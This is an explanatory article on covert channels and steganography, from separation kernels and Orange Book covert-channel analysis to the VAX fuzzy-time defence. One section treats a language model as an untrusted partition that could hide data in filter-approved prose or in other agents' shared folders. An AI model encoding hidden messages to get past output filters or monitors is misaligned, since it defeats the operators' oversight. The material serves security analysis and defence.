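# Covert Channels and Steganography as Breaches of Partitioning, from Separation Kernels to Language Models

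## What a partition promises and how information can cross it anyway

A separation kernel is an operating-system core that divides one computer into isolated partitions and lets information pass between them only along routes listed in a fixed policy. Aircraft, military systems and medical devices use such kernels to run programs of very different sensitivity on the same hardware. In *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) compared twenty of them. Every kernel whose size they could establish had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is short enough for engineers to attempt a mathematical proof that the isolation holds.

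Information can still cross the boundary. Programs can signal through a part of the machine that was not meant for communication (a covert channel), or hide a message inside traffic that the policy allows (steganography). Computer security researchers have worked on these leaks since the early 1970s. These leaks now matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a model's output often passes through a filter before it reaches anyone.

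### One machine that behaves like several

A ship's computer might have one processor and two partitions, a Secret one that holds the sailing orders and encryption keys, and an Unclassified one that runs the weather display and an open radio link to shore. Processors that handle this sort of mixture exist. *Turnstile A High Assurance Cross Domain Platform* (2007), from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, presents one that has a built-in separation kernel and can handle unclassified and Top Secret data at the same time.

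The kernel on the ship's computer gives each partition its own region of memory, and the hardware blocks any attempt to reach outside it. The kernel also decides when each partition gets the processor. Because completely isolated partitions would be of little use to each other, it has a list of permitted flows between them. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) explains that a kernel typically reads this list as configuration data when it starts. On the ship, the list might have two entries, one allowing weather reports to go from Unclassified to Secret and the other allowing a daily request for supplies to go from Secret to Unclassified.

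Rushby (1981) introduced the separation kernel in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. Security kernels had imposed one rule on the whole machine, typically that information may flow from less secret levels to more secret ones and never back. Ordinary tasks often had to break this rule. A program that managed the print queue at the highest level could not delete a low-level file after printing it. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted processes", which made it unclear exactly what a proof about the kernel established about the machine. Rushby suggested imagining each component in its own box, joined to the others by a few known wires. Security then depends partly on the physical separation of the boxes and partly on the few boxes that check what passes between them. The kernel only has to reproduce that arrangement on one processor, so that no component can detect the difference.

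His working example was a British kernel for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel took up about 5,000 words of memory. Each partition permanently owned its devices and a slice of memory. The designers banned direct memory access because it lets a device read and write memory without going through the hardware's protection.

To show that the listed wires are the only ones, Rushby proposed cutting them. In software, a wire between partitions A and B is a shared object that A can write and B can read, and cutting it means giving A and B separate private copies. If A and B are then completely isolated, the shared object was the only connection between them. Rushby set out six conditions to test for isolation, one of which is that an operation on behalf of A must leave B's view of the machine unchanged. Later researchers named a related property noninterference, which requires that nothing one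 partition does changes what another can observe, except through permitted flows.

None of Rushby's six conditions covers how long operations take. On the PDP-11 kernel, a partition kept the processor until it yielded, so another partition with access to a clock could presumably have distinguished long turns from short ones.

### Lampson's problem and four kinds of leak

Eight years earlier, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) had asked how a customer can give confidential data to a program somebody else wrote and be sure it will not pass the data to the program's owner. This is the confinement problem. The program could remember the data until the owner next called it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, in the locks that stop two programs from using one file at once, or in the load it put on the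 machine. Banning the program from calling any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Much of the later work has tried to enumerate the channels anyway. Covert channel analysis involves searching for channels, estimating how much each can carry and deciding what to do about it.

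The sender in these scenarios is usually a program because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, a disloyal person with a high clearance does not need a covert channel. The concern is a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that someone plants at a low level and that later runs at a higher one.

Suppose, then, that a Trojan horse in the Secret partition knows whether the ship sails tonight.

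By the standard definition, a covert channel is one that lets a process transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) quotes this definition from the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s. In a covert storage channel, one process writes a stored value and another reads it, each directly or indirectly. For example, if both partitions save files to one disk, the Trojan horse can fill the disk if the ship is to sail, and an Unclassified program can find out whether it will sail by trying to save a file.

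In a covert timing channel, one process varies its use of a shared resource and another observes the effect on response times. Here the Trojan horse uses either all or only part of its turn on the processor, and the Unclassified program measures how long it waits.

A side channel leaks information without a deliberate sender. For example, an encryption program in the Secret partition pushes other data out of the cache, a small, fast memory that both partitions use. An Unclassified program can then learn something about the key by measuring which of its own memory reads have become slower.

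Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an inspector does not notice the hidden message. The Trojan horse words the daily supply request so that an officer sees only an order for flour and rope, while an accomplice ashore recognizes the prearranged signal that the ship is sailing.

The distinctions between storage and timing channels, and between covert and side channels, are less firm than their definitions suggest. Gligor saw no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels, and showed that replacing a stored signal with a clock turns one into the other. The difference still matters in practice, because designers can often close a storage channel by changing the kernel's rules, for example by giving each partition a fixed share of the disk. A timing channel through a shared processor or memory bus exists under any rules for as long as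 the partitions share the hardware. Covert and side channels differ in whether the sender cooperates. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) treat the covert channel as the worst case for the rate of leakage, because sender and receiver work together, whereas a side-channel attacker has to synchronise with a victim who is not helping and then filter out the noise. They also warn that a clever attacker may find a way to use a covert channel's mechanism as a side channel.

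### Outside the permitted flows, or inside one

The disk and the supply request leak the same fact in different ways. The policy lists no flow from Secret to Unclassified through the disk, so that leak occurs outside the permitted flows. The supply request is a permitted flow, but the message carries more information than the policy was meant to allow.

Rushby's wire-cutting gives a test for whether a leak is inside a permitted flow or outside it, which is whether the leak survives when that flow is cut. Removing the supply request from the list of permitted flows stops the meaning hidden in the request but not the disk signal. Lampson's examples divide the same way, since a leak through the bill ends when the bills end, while a leak through the machine's load continues. The test also classifies a permitted message whose wording is clean but whose timing is a signal. Cutting the flow ends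 the signal too, so this leak is inside the permitted flow, even though an inspector who reads only the words will miss it.

Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels "not intended for information transfer at all" and classed the bill as a legitimate channel. Usage has since drifted, and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, calls the bill a covert channel. The distinction matters because the kernel's guarantee covers only leaks outside the permitted flows. A perfect kernel would ensure that the supply request travels from Secret to Unclassified by its one approved route, but it would not check what the request means. Rushby designed the kernel this way deliberately, leaving policy to the trusted components outside it.

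One such component is the guard, which inspects the messages of a permitted flow before they cross to another security domain. In the ACCAT Guard, an early military system that Rushby discusses, a human officer looked at every message bound for the less secret side. Another of his examples, a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network, had to let packet headers bypass the encryption unit unencrypted. The software that wrote those headers was too large to verify, so the design put a "censor" on the bypass to check that the traffic looked like headers. Rushby claimed only that the censor could reduce illicit communication to an acceptable rate, not that it could eliminate it.

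The remedies also differ. Designers can try to stop a leak outside the permitted flows by preventing the partitions from sharing whatever carries it. That does not help with the supply request, which the partitions are meant to share. For the bill, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the amount from published rates, so that the program cannot choose it. This works only if the customer can calculate the amount. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who can check only that the bill is roughly plausible. The program can then signal by choosing among the plausible amounts, and the check only limits how much it can leak.

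### A language model behind a content filter

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text in response to an input. Its operators often add a content filter, a program or second model that reads the output and blocks text that breaks a rule about content. The model corresponds to the untrusted partition in the ship's computer, its text to the permitted flow, and the filter to the guard. The model is untrusted because nobody has verified what it will do, whether or not it is malicious.

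The kernel's counterpart is whatever software confines the model to that one exit. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling agents (language models that can use tools and run programs), treats the agent and its model as possibly fully adversarial and forces every outside effect through a small fixed set of channels, such as files and the network. It assumes that those channels are the only ones, which is what a separation kernel is there to guarantee. If two supposedly isolated agents can both write to a forgotten shared folder, any leak through it runs outside the permitted flows, and no filter on their text will catch it.

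In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, a paper from a company, Metere (2026) observes that existing tools check where a message is going and whether it contains a recognisable secret. A message can pass both checks and read as ordinary prose while its text carries stolen data. Metere concedes that no defence stops every leak, since an agent can always convey one bit by sending or not sending a message.

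The comparison with a guard is imperfect because a guard on supply requests can require a form with a few fixed boxes, while a content filter has to check open prose, where one question has many acceptable answers. Like the customer who can judge only whether the bill looks plausible, the operator can judge only whether the answer does. Spare room in the text becomes a leak only if some receiver, whether a person, another model or another copy of the same one, can decode the message using a code shared with the sender.

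### How much gets through

Capacity is the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information without error. For the processor-turn signal the natural unit is bits per second. Say the Trojan horse gets ten turns a second and signals one bit with each. Without noise the capacity is 10 bits per second. If other programs disturb the timing so that the receiver misreads one bit in ten at random, part of the traffic has to go on correcting errors, and information theory puts the capacity per turn at

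C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = 0.1,

or about 0.53 bits. The noisy channel can therefore carry about 5.3 bits per second. Gligor gives a range of 5 to 300 for processor-scheduling channels on the workstations of his day.

Whether a channel's rate is dangerous depends on the secret. In one of Gligor's examples, a channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a 64-bit encryption key in under eleven minutes, while the key stays in use for an eight-hour working day. A single satellite image of 512 by 512 points at 8 bits each is about 2.1 million bits and would take about 243 days to leak through the same channel.

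For text, bits per message is the more useful unit. If a model could answer a question in 16 ways that the filter cannot distinguish, its choice among them can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and sixteen such answers would deliver the 64-bit key. The total leak is at most the capacity per message times the number of messages. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take far more.

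Schroeder de Witt objects that limiting the number of bits that leak may not limit the harm. An ordinary faulty program doesn't choose what it leaks, but a sender that can reason about the data may pick the most damaging fact. If the receiver already knows which fact to expect, only its value has to cross. The limit still protects the customer if the sender cannot choose in this way, if the two sides have no shared understanding of which fact matters, or if the remaining capacity is too small even for that fact. His note argues the point without experiments of its own, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute, since sixteen answers are enough to reveal the key and one supply request is enough to reveal that the ship sails tonight.

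## The Orange Book rules and the VAX security kernel

The US Defense Department published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria on 15 August 1983 and adopted a lightly revised version as a departmental standard in December 1985. Most people call the document the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. It set out criteria for judging whether a computer was fit to hold classified data, including figures for how much leakage the department would tolerate. Evaluators used it to grade operating systems, and developers who wanted one of the higher grades had to search their products for covert channels.

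Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large American computer maker, designed a security kernel for its VAX computers to earn the Orange Book's highest grade. Its engineers had to deal with a covert channel at least ten times faster than the standard's threshold for a high rate.

### What each grade required

The criteria run from division D, the lowest, to division A, the highest, and some divisions contain numbered classes. Covert channel analysis begins at class B2. According to Gligor's guide to the criteria, a B2 developer must search thoroughly for storage channels, determine the maximum rate of each by measurement or engineering estimate, and document the trade-offs involved in restricting them. The system must also be able to log events that could be part of using a storage channel. Class B3 extends the search to timing channels. Class A1, the highest, also requires formal methods,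 which means the analysis works from a mathematical specification of the system. Gligor adds that an ad hoc search is unacceptable at any of these classes because evaluators must be able to repeat the search.

The Orange Book gives these rates as guidance. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel as high-bandwidth if it exceeds 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could print it. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable "in most application environments", because every multilevel system has some slow channels deeply embedded in its design, and removing them could cost a great deal. Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

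People usually cite these three figures correctly but leave out the qualifications. Under the guideline, some systems may have to keep channels faster than 1 bit per second to perform acceptably, and auditing is the means of catching serious leaks through them.

None of the three figures comes from an estimate of harm. Gligor points out that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and he would set limits separately for each installation. If a system processes 10,000 of his satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection. Gligor thinks a channel that fast could be tolerable there. For his 64-bit encryption key, he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of that rate. The key would then expire before all of it had leaked.

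The satellite example is less reassuring than Gligor suggests, because it assumes that the attacker wants the images in bulk. Schroeder de Witt's objection to counting bits applies here too. A Trojan horse that could pick out the one important image would need only 200 seconds to leak it.

### Finding the channels

The analysis focuses on the trusted computing base, which is the kernel and any other software that enforces the security policy. Ordinary programs request services from it through a fixed set of calls, such as "open this file". Gligor represents a covert channel as a variable inside the trusted computing base, the calls that alter it, and the calls that let a program view it. The analyst looks for every such combination that would let information pass in violation of the policy.

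His example of the upgraded directory has all three. On a Unix-like system with security levels, an Unclassified user can create a Secret directory, and Secret programs can then put files in it. The directory's own entry sits in an Unclassified parent directory. Removing the directory changes the parent, so an Unclassified program may do it but a Secret program may not. Unix also refuses to remove a directory that isn't empty, so an Unclassified program can find out whether the directory contains a Secret file by trying to remove it and seeing whether it gets an error.

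A Trojan horse at the Secret level can therefore create or delete a file in the directory, and the Unclassified program receives one bit each time it tries to remove the directory. The variable is whether the directory is empty. The calls that create and delete files alter it, and the call that removes a directory views it. No program has read a file above its level or written one below it, so every access check has worked as intended. The channel is also free of noise, because the two programs can use a directory that no other program touches.

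In Multics, an older operating system, removing a directory also removed its contents, so the attempt always succeeded and revealed nothing. Changing Unix to do the same would close the channel, but existing programs may rely on the removal failing when the directory isn't empty.

Reference manuals are easy to get but leave out most of the internals, so a developer who relies on them can miss many such combinations. Gligor compared an analysis based on manuals with an automated analysis of the source code for three variables in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with security levels. The manual-based analysis missed about half of the relevant calls for one variable and a third for another.

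A formal specification has more detail but may not cover the whole program. When Honeywell's developers compared the code of their SCOMP system with its specification, they found that a significant amount of the code, including code for debugging and performance monitoring, had no counterpart in the specification. Analysts had treated such code as irrelevant to security, although its variables could still carry a signal. Source code can in principle reveal every storage channel except those in the hardware, but reading it is slow. Analyzing Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years.

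A common way to organise the search is the shared resource matrix, which Kemmerer proposed in 1983. The analyst lists the calls as rows and the shared variables as columns, and marks each cell R if the call reads the variable and M if it modifies it. Suppose a system has a disk that several security levels share and a warning that comes on when the disk is nearly full:

| Call | Free disk space | Low-space warning |
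|---|---|---|
| Save a file | R, M | M |
| Delete a file | R, M | M |
| Show the warning | R (indirect) | R |

The call that shows the warning never reads the amount of free space, but saving a file sets the warning according to that amount, so a program that sees the warning learns something about the free space. The analyst adds an R for each indirect read like this and repeats the process until there are no more to add, which is called taking the transitive closure.

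The analyst then looks for columns that contain both an R and an M. In the example, a Secret program can modify the free space by saving files, and an Unclassified program can read it through the warning. Kemmerer's method gives each such case one of four labels: the two programs already have a legal way to communicate, the information is useless, the sender and receiver are the same process, or, if none of these applies, there is a potential channel.

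Some potential channels cannot carry information in practice. In Unix, the calls for reading and writing a file share an internal routine, and some paths through that routine run only when a program is writing. An analysis of the routine alone will also associate those paths with the read call, which can never trigger them. A subtler case is the Unix call "fork", which starts a new process and modifies the system's table of open files by raising a counter in an existing entry. A sender signaling by filling the table needs to take up free entries, which fork does not do. To show that a channel is real, the analyst has to construct a working scenario with a sender and a receiver.

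Automated tools of the period had a worse problem with false alarms. A typical tool attached a rule to every statement in a specification, such as "if information flows from x to y, then y must be at least as secret as x", and tried to prove that the rule always held. On SCOMP, one tool left 68 formulas unproven, and only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 of them were false. Internal variables caused many of the false alarms because their security level changes depending on which program is making the call.

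Noninterference, which the previous section introduced informally, offers a more exact test. Write w for a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from program Y, and Y(w) for the output Y then receives. Write w/X for the same sequence with all of program X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if

Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every such sequence w.

The upgraded directory fails the test. Deleting the Secret program's file creation from the sequence allows the previously failed removal to succeed, which changes the Unclassified program's output. Goguen and Meseguer, who formulated the definition in 1982, later proved that an analyst can check it one step at a time instead of examining whole histories. Gligor still doubted the definition's usefulness for large kernels. He thought it was better suited to proving that trusted processes are isolated than to analyzing kernels full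 of shared variables, and in 1993 there were no automated tools for systems of significant size.

### Estimating the rate

Once a developer has a list of real channels, the criteria require the developer to determine the maximum rate of each. Gligor's guide assumes conditions that favour the attacker: no other programs are running, the receiver makes no errors, and the two sides lose no time synchronising. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by as much as 75 per cent, but a defender cannot count on them to be running.

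Tsai and Gligor proposed a simple formula for this case:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here b is the number of bits per signal, usually 1. Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, and Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next signal. Tcs is the time the processor takes to switch from one program to the other, which happens at least twice per bit. If setting takes 3 milliseconds, reading takes 11 and each switch takes 3, the cycle lasts 20 milliseconds and the channel carries 50 bits per second.

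The guide's measurements come from Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. One channel used the system's table of files in use. The sender filled the table or left room in it, and the receiver tried to open a file to find out which. Each cycle took 21.15 milliseconds, which gives 47.28 bits per second. This is below the rate the Orange Book calls "high" but far above the rate it considers usually acceptable.

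The upgraded directory channel was much slower. Creating a directory took 260 milliseconds, and the receiver had to create a new one after each successful removal. A removal attempt took 180 milliseconds if it succeeded and 3,020 if it failed. The average cycle took about 1.75 seconds, which gave a rate of 0.57 bits per second. Under the guideline, a developer could leave this channel in place but should be able to audit it.

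The formula assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often. If one signal is quicker than the other, a clever sender will choose a code that uses the quicker one more often. Millen's 1989 method allows for this by counting the different messages, N(t), that fit into a time t. The capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows.

For example, say that a 0 takes 10 milliseconds and a 1 takes 30. A message that lasts t milliseconds must start with a 0, followed by a message of length t − 10, or with a 1, followed by a message of length t − 30. So

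N(t) = N(t − 10) + N(t − 30).

Substituting N(t) = Axᵗ gives 1 = x⁻¹⁰ + x⁻³⁰. The largest solution is x ≈ 1.039, and log₂ x is about 0.055 bits per millisecond, or 55 bits per second. The average signal takes 20 milliseconds, so the simpler formula would give 50 bits per second. In most real channels, the time a signal takes also depends on the previous signal, because a table that is already full does not need to be filled again. Millen's method then uses one equation for each state of the channel.

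The two methods almost agree on the table of file records, at 47.63 and 47.28 bits per second. For the upgraded directory, the guide gives 0.512 by Millen's method and 0.572 by the simpler formula. Millen's method finds the maximum, so it should not give the lower figure for the same timings, and one of the two figures is probably wrong. The difference matters little here because both fall between 0.1 and 1 bit per second.

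A more serious weakness is that the criteria never required developers to consider several channels together. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable, but a Trojan horse that could run them in parallel, with several senders and receivers on different processors, could leak up to 9 bits per second. Gligor still recommends considering the combined rate when assessing the threat to a particular installation.

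### Eliminating, limiting or auditing

In Gligor's reading of the guideline, developers should first eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever they can, then reduce any that remain to 1 bit per second or less where possible. They should provide auditing for channels that still exceed 0.1 bits per second, and may ignore anything slower.

Designers usually eliminate a channel by stopping programs at different levels from sharing something. For example, the kernel can give each level a fixed portion of memory, but then one level's memory may sit idle while another level runs short. Other separations don't slow the system much. In System V Unix, for instance, designers can give each security level its own set of names for the shared objects that programs set up to exchange messages.

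Other channels are easier to slow down than to remove. Many systems number new processes consecutively, so a receiver can start two processes and learn from any gap in their numbers whether the sender started one in between. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second. If the kernel assigns the numbers at random, the rate can fall to almost nothing, with very little overhead.

Delays work well against channels in which the sender exhausts a resource, because the kernel can add the delay only when a request fails for lack of that resource, and legitimate programs seldom encounter that error. If a channel uses successful calls, a delay would slow every program that makes them. Designers can also run dummy processes that change the shared variables at random, but these slow the machine as well as the channel.

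Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on the risk of discovery to deter its use. However, a sender can encrypt the data first, so that nobody can tell from the log what leaked. The same call may be innocent in one situation and part of a covert channel in another, and the audit records in use in 1993 had no field for the internal variable that would help to distinguish them. A pair of programs could also spread signals over several channels so that their use of any one looked like noise. The criteria required only that a system be able to audit its storage channels, so the auditing could be left off.

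### Why shared hardware leaks under any specification

The upgraded directory channel results from a design decision about how one call behaves. Gligor distinguishes such channels from "fundamental" ones, which appear in any system whose programs share processors, memory or the connections between them, no matter how its designers specify the calls.

One of these is the signal sent through turns on a shared processor. Another uses the bus, which carries data between processors and memory. Each instruction that refers to memory occupies the bus for at least one memory cycle, and a second processor that needs the bus at that moment has to wait. A program on the second processor can find out whether the first was busy by timing a standard series of memory operations.

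These signals need no call to the kernel, so there is no error message to change and no place in the kernel's code to insert a delay or a log entry. Giving each processor its own cache reduces bus traffic but does not remove the channel, because the two programs can work through more data than their caches hold.

Gligor describes how to stop the bus channel by letting processes run at the same time only if they have the same security level. If every waiting process has a different level, all but one processor sits idle. He suggests letting administrators turn this mode on when needed. The claim that shared hardware always leaks therefore applies only to programs that compete for it freely. Researchers later pursued the alternative, partitioning the hardware in time and space.

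### Digital's kernel for the VAX

*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel that makes one VAX behave like several separate computers. Each virtual machine can run either of Digital's two ordinary operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32, with its usual applications. The kernel keeps the virtual machines apart and controls what they share, so they correspond to Rushby's partitions. The designers were aiming for class A1, so they had to analyse timing channels as well as storage channels.

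One of the channels, which Karger and his colleague John Wray described in 1991, involved the arm that moves across a disk to reach data. To save time, a disk system may serve requests in the order in which the arm can reach them. Suppose a Secret virtual machine moves the arm, and an Unclassified one then requests two pieces of data, one on each side of it. The order of the replies reveals something about where the Secret machine left the arm.

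The receiver in this example does not need a clock because it only has to note which reply came first. The arm's position behaves like a stored value that one side writes and the other reads, although most people would expect a channel in disk scheduling to be a timing channel. The distinction mattered under the criteria because a B2 developer had to search only for storage channels. Wray (1992) questioned the division between storage and timing channels and discussed channels that do not fit clearly into either category.

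The memory-bus channel was a harder problem because it was fast. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes how it works on a machine with several processors. In each millisecond, a program on the Secret side either floods the bus with requests or makes none. A program on the Unclassified side makes requests constantly and measures how quickly the system serves them. It reads slow service as a 1 and normal service as a 0, which gives 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, a 64-bit key would leak in 64 milliseconds. Digital could not redesign the hardware through the kernel's software, and giving up the second processor would have defeated the purpose of having it.

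### Fuzzy time

Hu, at Digital, developed a set of techniques called fuzzy time to counter such channels. A receiver on the bus needs a clock to measure how fast its requests complete. Fuzzy time makes every clock available to the receiver inaccurate, without changing the bus.

That involves more than the time-of-day clock, because any event that happens at a predictable moment can serve as a reference, including the signal that a disk has finished reading or the arrival of data from a terminal. Gray explains that the VAX kernel holds all such events and delivers them together at the next tick of a clock whose intervals vary at random, with an average of 20 milliseconds. Programs also get the time of day only at these ticks, and the kernel rounds it to the nearest tenth of a second.

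The receiver can now take about 50 readings per second, down from 1,000. The sender could make up only a little of this loss by using more than two levels of load on the bus so that each reading carries more than one bit, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of levels. Four levels would double the bits per reading, but making up the whole loss would take 20 bits per reading, which requires more than a million distinguishable levels. Random ticks make even a few extra levels hard to use.

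Fuzzy time also disrupts synchronisation. Every processor has its own random clock, so the sender cannot predict when the receiver's next reading will begin or end. If a signal starts halfway through a reading, that reading mixes it with the previous signal. The sender therefore has to hold each signal for longer, which lowers the rate further.

Hu reported that these changes reduced the bus channel's capacity from more than 1,000 bits per second to less than 10. They took up 5 to 6 per cent of processor time on benchmarks with several programs running. Gligor thought this overhead low enough to be practical even where performance was a significant concern.

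The figure of 10 bits per second does not establish the channel's maximum rate, though. Gray learned from Hu and Wray that the team had written a sender and a receiver, run them on the real system and measured how fast they communicated. The channel can carry at least as much as the test achieved, but a better pair of programs might have communicated faster. The capacity remained unknown, and Hu told Gray that the team had believed determining it was intractable.

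Gray tried to calculate the capacity and also failed. Because the fuzzy clock's next tick depends on when the last one came, he could not treat each signal separately and had to consider whole histories. For a period of t milliseconds, let Iₜ be the sender's sequence of inputs and Oₜ what the receiver observes. The capacity in bits per second is the limit, as t grows, of

Cₜ = (1000 / t) × max I(Iₜ; Oₜ).

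The mutual information I(Iₜ; Oₜ) measures how much the observations reveal about the inputs, and the maximum is over every way of choosing the inputs. Even if the sender can only turn its traffic on or off each millisecond, a tenth of a second allows 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, more than 10³⁰. Gray could find neither a formula for the answer nor a way to approximate it numerically, and he left the question open.

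In *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, Trostle (1993) models an operating system with fuzzy time and, using the VAX kernel's average interval of 20 milliseconds, predicts a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. This may not be the channel that Hu measured, since one of Trostle's remedies is to redesign the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. But it suggests that a system can pass a test on one timing channel while a faster one remains. The figure is a prediction rather than a measurement, and Trostle thought that his countermeasures would close or reduce the channels he analysed.

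Fuzzy time moved the bus channel out of the Orange Book's "high" range. Neither Hu's test nor Trostle's model puts the system's timing channels below 1 bit per second. The improvement does much to protect a large archive but very little to protect a key, since a 64-bit key leaks in 6.4 seconds at 10 bits per second.

Gray also lists drawbacks that the 5 to 6 per cent figure leaves out. The figure measures how much work the machine gets through, not how long a user waits for a reply. Each disk request waits for a fuzzy tick on its way out, and the answer waits for another on its way back. A database makes many such requests and might slow down noticeably, but Digital's published work did not analyse this. Programs that control machinery in real time may need an accurate clock, and those that do could not use the system.

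Shared memory causes a further difficulty, because the security policy allows a Secret program to read Unclassified data. If these reads were fast, the Unclassified receiver could write each of its clock ticks to shared memory, and the Secret sender could use them to synchronise and leak data downwards faster. The design therefore called for the kernel to blur the timing of these reads as well, which could rule out some database methods that need to read lower-level data quickly.

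The scheme also uses random numbers at a high rate. Hu acknowledged that the designers had accepted lower-quality numbers to produce enough of them. An attacker who could predict the numbers, or work them out afterwards, could reconstruct the ticks and undo much of the protection.

Gray proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning. The hardware that connects each processor to the bus switches at random between an insecure mode, in which the processors compete for the bus, and a secure mode. Programs can keep accurate clocks, and the designer can calculate exactly how much capacity the channel loses for a given reduction in performance. Always staying in the secure mode closes the channel completely. But the method requires different bus hardware, whereas Digital could add fuzzy time to its kernel.

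Digital cancelled the VAX security kernel project. The latest version had no shared memory between virtual machines, but the developers had planned to add it, with fuzzy timing, in a future release.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* draws a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of such systems: processors that handle several security levels at once seem inherently either impractical or insecure. It recommends giving each processor a single level and building disk drives and network units that can safely serve several levels. This design is close to the arrangement of separate boxes and known wires that Rushby wanted his kernel to imitate. It removes the shared processor and memory bus, but the disk drives and network units remain shared, and someone must still analyse them for channels.

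## The 2007 United States requirements for separation kernels

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, eventually replaced the Orange Book. In it, a protection profile lists the security requirements for one type of product, and each vendor must show how its product meets them. The Information Assurance Directorate, the branch of the National Security Agency (NSA) that protected government systems, published the profile for separation kernels in 2007 as the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*.

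*Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, explains many of the choices in the profile, which they spent four years writing for NSA. The profile was the first that the US government approved for "high robustness" products, which must withstand sophisticated attackers pursuing very valuable data.

A kernel can meet the profile and still have covert channels. The developer must find them and estimate their capacity. The profile assumes that the programs running on the kernel will not use them.

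### A table of permitted flows

The profile turns Rushby's few known wires into a table of rules called the partitioned information flow policy. A flow consists of a program, a resource it uses, and a direction, such as read or write. The kernel blocks every flow that its configuration data does not allow. If an operation would cause several flows, the kernel permits it only if the rules allow all of them.

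The rules can apply to whole partitions or to individual programs. On the ship's computer, a partition rule might let every Secret program read the Unclassified partition. A rule for the encryption program could then stop that program from reading anything there, because it doesn't need to.

According to Levin and colleagues, the original draft required a flow to pass both tests. For a program s, a resource r and a direction m,

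allowed(s, r, m) = I(s, r, m) and P(p(s), p(r), m),

where I is the individual rule, P is the partition rule, and p(s) and p(r) are the partitions that contain s and r. In 2006 NSA directed the team to let individual rules take precedence. In the published version, an individual rule can allow a flow, deny it or be blank, and the partition rule decides only if the individual rule is blank. (A system can also use partition rules alone.)

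An individual rule can therefore permit a flow that the partition rules forbid. A security officer who checks only the partition table, the much shorter of the two, could miss that flow. Levin and colleagues note that vendors may still make the original version their default, since the published policy permits everything the original does.

The profile also requires a one-way ordering of the flows, to show which programs need special trust. On the ship, weather reports go from Unclassified to Secret and supply requests go the other way. If the officer takes the weather flow as the basic policy, the supply requests go against it, so the program that sends them must be trustworthy enough to protect the data on both sides. The Information Assurance Directorate explains that once the rules allow such a flow, it is "generally intractable" to determine which information will cross.

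### Requirement AVA_CCA_EXP.2

The kernel makes some resources available to programs, such as blocks of memory, and keeps others, such as its own tables, for internal use. The profile treats a flow of information that violates the policy as a flaw in the kernel if it passes through a resource that programs can use directly, and as a covert channel if it passes indirectly, through one of the kernel's internal resources.

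Ideally, no partition could detect another's use of a shared resource. The profile suggests giving each partition fixed periods of processor time, but does not require developers to achieve this ideal everywhere. One requirement limits the capacity of covert channels but leaves the developer to fill in the maximum. Gligor had wanted such limits to depend on the installation, but a developer who sells one kernel to many customers does not know what secrets each will keep on it.

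Requirement AVA_CCA_EXP.2 governs the covert channel analysis. It has two clauses on what the developer must do (D), six on what the documentation must contain (C) and three on what NSA's evaluator must do (E).

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 2.1D | The developer searches for covert channels between partitions, judged against the flow policy. |
| 2.2D | The developer provides documentation of the analysis. |
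| 2.1C | The documentation identifies the channels and estimates their capacity. |
| 2.2C | It describes the search procedures and the information needed to carry out the analysis. |
| 2.3C | It states every assumption made during the analysis. |
| 2.4C | It describes how the developer estimated capacity, using worst-case scenarios. |
| 2.5C | It describes the worst-case way to exploit each channel. |
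| 2.6C | It gives evidence that the search method is systematic. |
| 2.1E | NSA confirms that the documentation meets these requirements. |
| 2.2E | NSA confirms that the results show the kernel meets its functional requirements. |
| 2.3E | NSA tests selected parts of the analysis. |

The functional requirements in clause 2.2E include the capacity limit, so NSA checks the kernel against a figure that the developer chose.

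Clause 2.4C rules out relying on a single successful test, such as Hu's on the VAX memory bus. But Gray failed to calculate that channel's capacity, which suggests that the developer can only roughly estimate the capacity of some timing channels. Also, NSA has to test only some of the results.

The stated assumptions matter to whoever builds a system on the kernel. For example, a developer might estimate the capacity of a timing channel assuming that no partition has a clock finer than a millisecond. A customer who then gives a partition direct access to a finer clock can no longer rely on the estimate.

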